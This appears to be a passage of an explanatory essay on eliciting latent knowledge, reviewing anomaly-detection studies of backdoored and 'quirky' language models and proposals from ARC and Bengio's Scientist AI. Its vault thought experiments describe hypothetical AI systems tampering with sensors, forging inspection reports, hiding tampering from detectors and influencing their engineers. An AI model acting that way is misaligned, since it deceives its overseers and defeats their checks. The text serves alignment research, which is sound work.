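Fabien Roger and colleagues introduced an early set of tests in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). They generated stories, questions about the stories, and fallible measurements of the answers. The measurements matched the truth in a trusted set but could be wrong elsewhere, and a detector had to find the false ones. As with the direct translator and the human simulator, the trusted set can't distinguish a model that has learned the truth from one that has learned what the measurements jointly indicate.

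In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested detectors on quirky models, which answer correctly when the prompt names Alice but not when it names Bob. With only two names, a detector could succeed just by flagging any prompt that didn't say "Alice", so they used 16 names of each kind. They fitted detectors to easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with new names of both kinds. Many of the detectors measured how far a model's activations were from their usual range.

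The best detector, which had also seen the test questions without labels, had an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral 7B but only 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. The best detectors that had seen only trusted data scored 0.852 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama. Results on arithmetic were often close to perfect for both models. On Llama's other tasks, the best scores were between 0.56 and 0.74. In three of those tasks, Llama had failed to learn different behaviour for the two kinds of name, so there was little to detect. It had learned to behave differently when judging the sentiment of a text, but the detectors averaged only 0.53 on that task. Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may help when little is at stake but are not ready for high stakes.

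On Mistral, the best detector also scored 0.926 on questions where Bob's method happens to give the right answer. It therefore succeeds at detecting an unusual mechanism, but would raise false alarms if used to catch wrong answers.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) got much better results in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* with a method that doesn't examine activations. They make many small random changes to a model's weights and record how each change affects its loss on each input. If two inputs rely on the same mechanisms, their losses should rise and fall together. An input is suspicious if its loss doesn't move with the losses on trusted inputs.

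They tested their method mainly on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. On language models, its AUROC was between 0.98 and 1.00. In one test, the model gave a hostile reply whenever a biography implied that the user was a software engineer. Their method scored 0.982, and the best of the four methods that read activations scored 0.761. When they trained a model to disguise its activations, their method scored 1.000 and the best competing method 0.910. On image models, they used a measure that rewards blocking attacks and penalises lost accuracy, and gives 0.5 to a defence that does nothing. Their method averaged 0.93 and the next best 0.83. When only 0.1% of the training images contained the trigger, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59.

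This is strong evidence that a detector can separate two mechanisms without anyone defining either of them. But a backdoor is an easy case because someone adds it to a model that already works without it. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden backdoor has to use directions in the weights that barely affect normal performance, which is why its losses move separately. The predictor could forecast a robber's screen with the same knowledge of light and objects that it uses for everything else, in which case the losses might move together.

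The method also picks out inputs that are new but harmless. When Keenan and colleagues gave an image model photographs of house numbers, which it had never learned to classify, the photographs formed their own group, far from all the other inputs. They rightly count this as a sign that the method is general, but it is also exactly what Matolcsi fears will happen with the nanobots.

For each trusted case, people have to trust the mechanism behind the output as well as the output itself. When 5% of the trusted images secretly contained the trigger, the AUROC of one version fell from 0.997 to 0.878. The method is also slow. It takes about 12 seconds per input for a model with two billion parameters, while methods that read activations take about a tenth of a second.

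### What a false alarm and a miss would cost

Someone also has to decide how suspicious a case must be to raise an alarm. One option Keenan and colleagues mention is to set the threshold so that 5% of trusted cases would raise an alarm. Suppose the vault's search considers a million plans with good-looking videos, and ten of them involve tampering. At this threshold, a detector that catches 95% of tampering would also flag about 50,000 harmless plans.

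If these are scattered at random among the harmless plans, the owners lose very little, because 950,000 remain. If they include every new kind of defence, the vault can use only defences like those in the trusted data, and may lose the diamond to a new kind of thief. ARC thinks a restricted system could still protect the diamond better than people can. It could use plans too complicated for anyone to follow, as long as the diamond appeared on camera for the normal reason.

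If the detector's mistakes are independent, there is about a 40% chance that it misses at least one of the ten tampering plans. The search chooses the plan with the best-looking video, and a fake can look better than any real video. One bad plan among 950,000 can therefore lead to the loss of the diamond, although it would hardly matter if the search chose at random. Even when a detector's average accuracy is high, the search can reliably find its mistakes.

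If a model is deceptive, an alarm lets people shut it down and retrain it on the case that triggered the alarm. ARC points out that this may not be enough, because in some settings even a short shutdown could be catastrophic, and in others people would be no better at judging the flagged case than they were before.

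## Replacing knowledge with the prediction of consequences

An alarm from an anomaly detector shows that a plan works in an unusual way, but not whether the owners will still have their diamond next week. To find that out, they could replace the question "Is the diamond in the room?" with questions about things that somebody will later observe. They could ask the predictor what a second camera will show, what an inspector will write after visiting the vault, or what a panel of experts will conclude after a month with all the records. The predictor already forecasts videos and could learn to forecast these things in the same way, so nobody would have to translate its internal variables or decide what it knows.

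### Scoring a forecast

A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier. If a forecaster gives an event the probability $p$, the penalty is

$$(p-o)^2,$$

where $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.9 therefore costs 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

Suppose that inspectors find the diamond after 80% of plans of a certain type. A predictor that always forecasts $p$ for these plans has an average penalty of

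$$0.8(1-p)^2+0.2p^2=(p-0.8)^2+0.16.$$

If an event happens 80% of the time and a predictor always gives it probability $p$, the predictor's expected squared error is $0.8(1-p)^2 + 0.2p^2$. This is 0.16 if $p$ is 0.8, about 0.196 if $p$ is 0.99, and 0.25 if $p$ is 0.5. The predictor minimises this error by forecasting the true frequency, and statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. The calculation uses only forecasts and outcomes, so someone who denies that the predictor has beliefs can still use it to tell good forecasts from bad ones.

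But the owners can score a forecast only if they see the outcome. If they reject every plan with a low forecast, they never learn whether those forecasts were right. They could test some of the rejected plans with a worthless stone in the vault, but there may be no such substitute when failure would be a disaster.

### Three plans

The owners are comparing plans A and B. The predictor gives a 0.99 chance that the camera will show a diamond under each plan. The owners then ask about an inspection a week later, in which a jeweller will open the vault and test the stone. The predictor gives a 0.98 chance that the jeweller's report will describe a real diamond under plan A, but only a 0.03 chance under plan B. If the owners require at least 0.95 on both forecasts, they will choose A without asking what the predictor knows about robbers.

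Now add plan C, under which the security system keeps the jeweller out and writes the report itself:

| Plan | Camera will show a diamond | Report will describe a real diamond | What happens to the diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.98 | It stays in the vault |
| B | 0.99 | 0.03 | A robber swaps it for a fake |
| C | 0.99 | 0.98 | A robber swaps it for a fake, and the system forges the report |

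The forecasts no longer separate a good plan from a disastrous one, even though 0.98 is the correct forecast for a forged report that almost always describes a real diamond. The average penalty on that forecast is about 0.02 under both A and C, so a proper scoring rule does not reward the predictor for treating the two plans differently.

The owners could ask what an *uncorrupted* inspection would find. An honest answer might be 0.98 for A and 0.02 for C, which would solve the problem. But scoring that answer requires knowing which inspections were corrupt, which is the kind of hidden fact ELK was supposed to reveal.

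### Adding sensors and experiments

The owners could instead add a second inspection that exposes plan C, but the search may then find a plan D that corrupts both inspections. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues didn't want to depend on extra sensors. They worry most about cases like the jeweller's, in which the system incapacitates a human inspector and then writes the report itself.

In the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, Christiano considers several cleverer ways to use sensors, including keeping some in reserve. People would never ask the predictor to forecast these sensors, but would check their readings before labelling training data for a reporter. They could then correctly label some cases that fool the main camera. But the reporter could learn to forecast the reserve sensors too, and then say what a person who saw every reading would conclude.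 It might notice the sensors, or guess where they are from people's past behaviour.

Another proposal is to train a model to forecast a sensor's readings from a description of the sensor, and then use it to forecast readings for sensors that nobody has installed. Every description in training belongs to a real sensor, so if the model detects that a new description matches no sensor, it may infer that something odd has happened to the data and forecast what such data would contain. Even if the model forecasts as though the sensor were installed, as people intended, the result may not help. If the system tampers with every sensor it finds, it would have tampered with this one too, so the tampered reading is the correct forecast, as in plan C but with an imaginary inspection.

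People could also experiment afterwards. For example, a second AI might tell them how to build an X-ray machine that shows the vault is empty. However, the system may already control the instruments that would record the result, or the experiment may itself tamper with the sensors and produce false evidence of a problem. One could try to distinguish real evidence from false by counting the steps needed to make something look wrong, on the theory that exposing old tampering takes fewer steps than tampering from scratch.

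Christiano imagines a system for which tampering that takes $10N+100$ steps takes $N$ steps to undo and thereby expose. A simple attempt of 200 steps takes 10 steps to expose. But if the system spends 3,100 steps on tampering, exposing it takes 300, which is more than the 200 steps a simple attempt takes from scratch. By this test, a thoroughly corrupted vault looks safer than an untouched one.

Christiano also considers detecting hidden tampering by looking for similar plans whose tampering is visible. A plan that makes the camera show a diamond may be almost the same as one that makes it show something impossible. If people change a few steps and get an impossible picture, they know something is wrong. But a system could begin by installing a device that shuts itself off unless the system's next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. Any change to the plan would then prevent the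 tampering, so people would find no similar plan with visible tampering.

Several entries in the 2022 contest instead rewarded a reporter when its answers helped a second AI forecast future observations or defend the sensors. An honest account of the room should help with both. But the Alignment Research Center pointed out that a reporter could use its answers as a code. When observations don't settle a question, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, the reporter can give whichever answer passes on the most useful information. Observations may also fail to settle whether someone has tampered with the camera.

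### Predictive success and truth

Abram Demski objects to treating truth as nothing more than successful prediction. On that view, a system's claims are true if they correctly predict its own observations, so claims about people or external objects don't refer to anything beyond those observations. The view also makes it unclear how to translate between two systems with different sensors, since each system's claims are only about its own observations.

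Plan C illustrates this objection, because it produces the same camera footage and jeweller's report as plan A, but the owners wanted a diamond, not a report about one. The objection therefore rules out using forecasts to define what is true or what the predictor knows. It doesn't rule out using them only to choose plans, provided there are reasons independent of the forecasts to think that the inspections are hard to corrupt.

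### Whether tampering leaves traces

There may often be such reasons. Christiano grants that the hopes behind the sensor proposals may hold in practice, and aims only to show that they could fail. In one of his counterexamples, an army of tiny machines replaces everything in the room with replicas. If someone breaks an egg, the machines imitate the sound of cracking and quickly make a yolk. A contestant replied that some tiny sensor should detect such an army before all of it was active, and that people could cover most ways of sensing anything because the number of ways is limited.

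A forecast can also reveal tampering that is incomplete. Suppose the owners have 20 kinds of inspection and choose one by lot after the plan has finished. If the diamond is gone, a corrupted inspection reports a real diamond 98% of the time and an honest one 2% of the time. For a plan that corrupts 15 of the 20, the right forecast is

$$0.75\times0.98+0.25\times0.02=0.74,$$

well short of the 0.95 that the owners require. Even a plan that corrupts 19 scores only about 0.93. The predictor has to take every possible draw into account, so the owners learn that something is wrong before anyone carries out the plan.

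This helps if corrupting each inspection takes separate effort. It fails if one step corrupts them all, as when the system takes control of the office that receives the reports. The owners could also ask about later dates, such as whether anyone will discover a fake within ten years. A longer period gives people more chances to discover it, but it also gives a capable system more time to prevent discovery, and people would have to wait ten years to score the forecast. I expect these checks to catch most tampering when it is difficult or takes many resources. They offer much less protection when the search can compare millions of plans and needs only one that passes.

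### Letting future people choose

The forecasts so far have concerned a diamond, which people can recognise on sight. With powerful AI, people would also have to judge plans whose long-term results they can't yet understand. Christiano and colleagues suggest that people could leave these judgements to their future selves.

Suppose an AI using this scheme is deciding whether to lock a door. It predicts two versions of its owner tomorrow, one for each choice, and today's owner decides which of them would be the better judge. If one has missed a meal and the other hasn't, the owner might choose the one who has eaten. That person then chooses among the possible people of the following day, and so on. At any step, the owner can also pick somebody else who seems wiser. After a long series of choices, the AI predicts what the last person in the chain would think of each original action, and takes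 the one that person would like best.

The AI has to keep people safe, gather resources for them, and leave the use of those resources to them. It doesn't have to foresee the opinions of distant generations in detail. It can't gain by making people easy to please, because the person who judges a possible future isn't the person living in it.

This needs more than forecasts of what people will say. A cheerful owner on tomorrow's video might be an actor, a machine built to look like the owner, or the real owner with tiny computers controlling some neurons, and all of them could give the same interview. Christiano and colleagues therefore have the chooser ask further questions at each step, and assume that a solution to ELK makes the answers honest. Future people can supply better values and concepts, but today's owner still has to know whether tomorrow's owner is alive and unharmed. In the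 vault example, the owners under plan C may be delighted with the jeweller's report, and their approval would count in the plan's favour unless someone told the chooser about the forgery.

Christiano and colleagues don't expect honest answers to expose every manipulation. Suppose a ten-second advertisement, designed by a brilliant marketer, leads someone five years later to devote their life to making paperclips. Nothing in those five years looks wrong to the person choosing, so there may be no question that would expose the manipulation. Their remedy depends on such manipulation being "rare by default", since it happens only if somebody selects an action very carefully. If the person could have watched any of 1,000 advertisements and only one would have led them to take up paperclips, the choosers can rely on the other 999.

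Unusual results aren't always wrong, though. If people slowly lost their minds in most possible atmospheres, averaging over atmospheres would make sanity look abnormal. The AI would need to recognise that the familiar atmosphere is the one people are adapted to. The remedy also requires forecasts about worlds that never happen. Nobody can score those forecasts, and Christiano and colleagues are unsure whether an AI could answer questions about such worlds.

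### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio's research programme is also based on prediction, but the predictions aren't limited to what people will observe. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world rather than act in it. One part would generate theories that explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. It could help researchers, or serve as a guardrail that blocks another AI's actions when they look too dangerous.

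LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal, developed the idea in 2026. In March, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, described agency in terms of intelligence, goals and the means to act, and proposed increasing intelligence while limiting the other two. In July, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a formal safety case. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio that year, Bengio now believes the same predictor could also drive a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the approach would be as sound in practice and fear it will arrive too late to matter.

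Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the full safety case in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their predictor assigns probabilities to statements in ordinary language, and its training data distinguishes facts from claims. Direct measurements, proofs and the outputs of computer programs count as facts. In nearly all other cases, the data records only who said what, as LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* puts it.

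For the vault, the data would include "The jeweller's report describes a real diamond". "The diamond is real" would be a separate, unobserved statement with its own probability. For every claim someone makes, the system has to consider the claim's truth as one possible explanation of why they made it. Under plan C, the predictor could therefore assign 0.98 to the report describing a real diamond and 0.02 to the diamond being in the vault. Forecasts of what the camera and the report will show could not represent that difference.

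Training aims at the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that a statement has once we update a prior on all the data. For a statement $y$ in a context $x$, with prior $P_0$ and data $D_n$, the target is

$$P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x,D_n).$$

Training must never reward a predictor for the effects of its released answers. Otherwise, a predictor rewarded for accurate forecasts might learn to give answers that make the world easier to forecast or that influence its engineers. The vault's owners would take this risk if they kept adjusting their predictor based on how its forecasts turned out. Bengio and colleagues allow such outcomes to be used only as ordinary data in a later, separate training run.

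The design is still far from a working system. Bengio and colleagues list what the process for separating facts from claims must achieve, but give no complete algorithm. Their claims about accuracy hold only in the limit, as data and computation grow.

### Probabilities for things nobody observes

Nobody can score a probability for an unobserved statement against an outcome. Bengio and colleagues instead compare it with the posterior, which the prior and the data determine even if the statement is about a person's secret intentions. "The posterior probability that the diamond is gone is below 0.05" is therefore a mathematical claim that is either true or false.

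Predicting consequences avoids much of the sceptical case against knowledge, because the target is what the data supports given a certain prior, not what some activations mean or what the network believes. The target depends on the prior roughly as usable information depends on a class of readers, and it is just as objective once someone has chosen the prior. But nobody can calculate this posterior for a realistic prior, so people can't check an answer by calculating the correct one.

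The meaning of the statements is a bigger difficulty. "The diamond is in the vault" could come to mean either that the diamond is there or that a careful inspector would say it is. The two readings give the same answer in nearly every recorded case, but different answers for plan C. This is again the choice between the direct translator and the human simulator, now applied to the meaning of sentences in the predictor.

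Bengio and colleagues argue that a wrong reading would be hard to sustain, because the same words appear in paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements, and because one real diamond explains many people's reports more simply than a separate story about each person. This counts against arbitrary readings, but less strongly against "what a careful inspector would say", which is also simple and also explains the reports. They treat the correct reading as an assumption to be tested in any real system. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about the programme, Bengio says he can't completely rule out that the meanings will drift, and suggests comparing them with those of an ordinary language model. But an ordinary model learns mostly from what people write, so its meanings might be wrong in the same way.

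A predictor that is unsure of the meaning does less harm than one that has settled on the wrong reading. Suppose the diamond has a 0.02 chance of being in the vault on the correct reading of plan C and 0.98 on the wrong one. If the predictor gives the wrong reading a weight of 90%, its answer is

$$0.9\times0.98+0.1\times0.02\approx0.88.$$

That leaves about a 12% chance that the diamond is gone, so a guardrail with a 5% limit would block the plan. If the weight is 99%, the chance falls to about 3% and the guardrail would allow the plan. People don't need to settle the exact meaning, as long as the predictor assigns enough probability to other meanings.

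Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network may contain beliefs it never puts into words, and that their design only partly solves ELK. In the talk, Bengio accepts that the system may know things it does not reveal, but argues that with enough data and computation people could still trust its *confident* answers, and could refuse to act whenever it is unsure.

The safety case is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors, which training is very unlikely to produce by chance. This argument doesn't depend on finding every hidden belief. Bengio illustrates the odds with the board game Go. If only 1% of the available moves are good at each turn, a random player has a $0.01^{100}$, or $10^{-200}$, chance of making 100 good moves in a row.

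That figure assumes that the moves are independent. But misreading one sentence could produce 100 wrong answers about the diamond, all consistent with one another, and if the chance of misreading it is 1%, the chance of all 100 errors is also 1%. The guarantee also measures errors against the posterior, not against the world. If, under the posterior, "the diamond is in the vault" means that an inspector would say so, a predictor that approves plan C has made no error by that measure.
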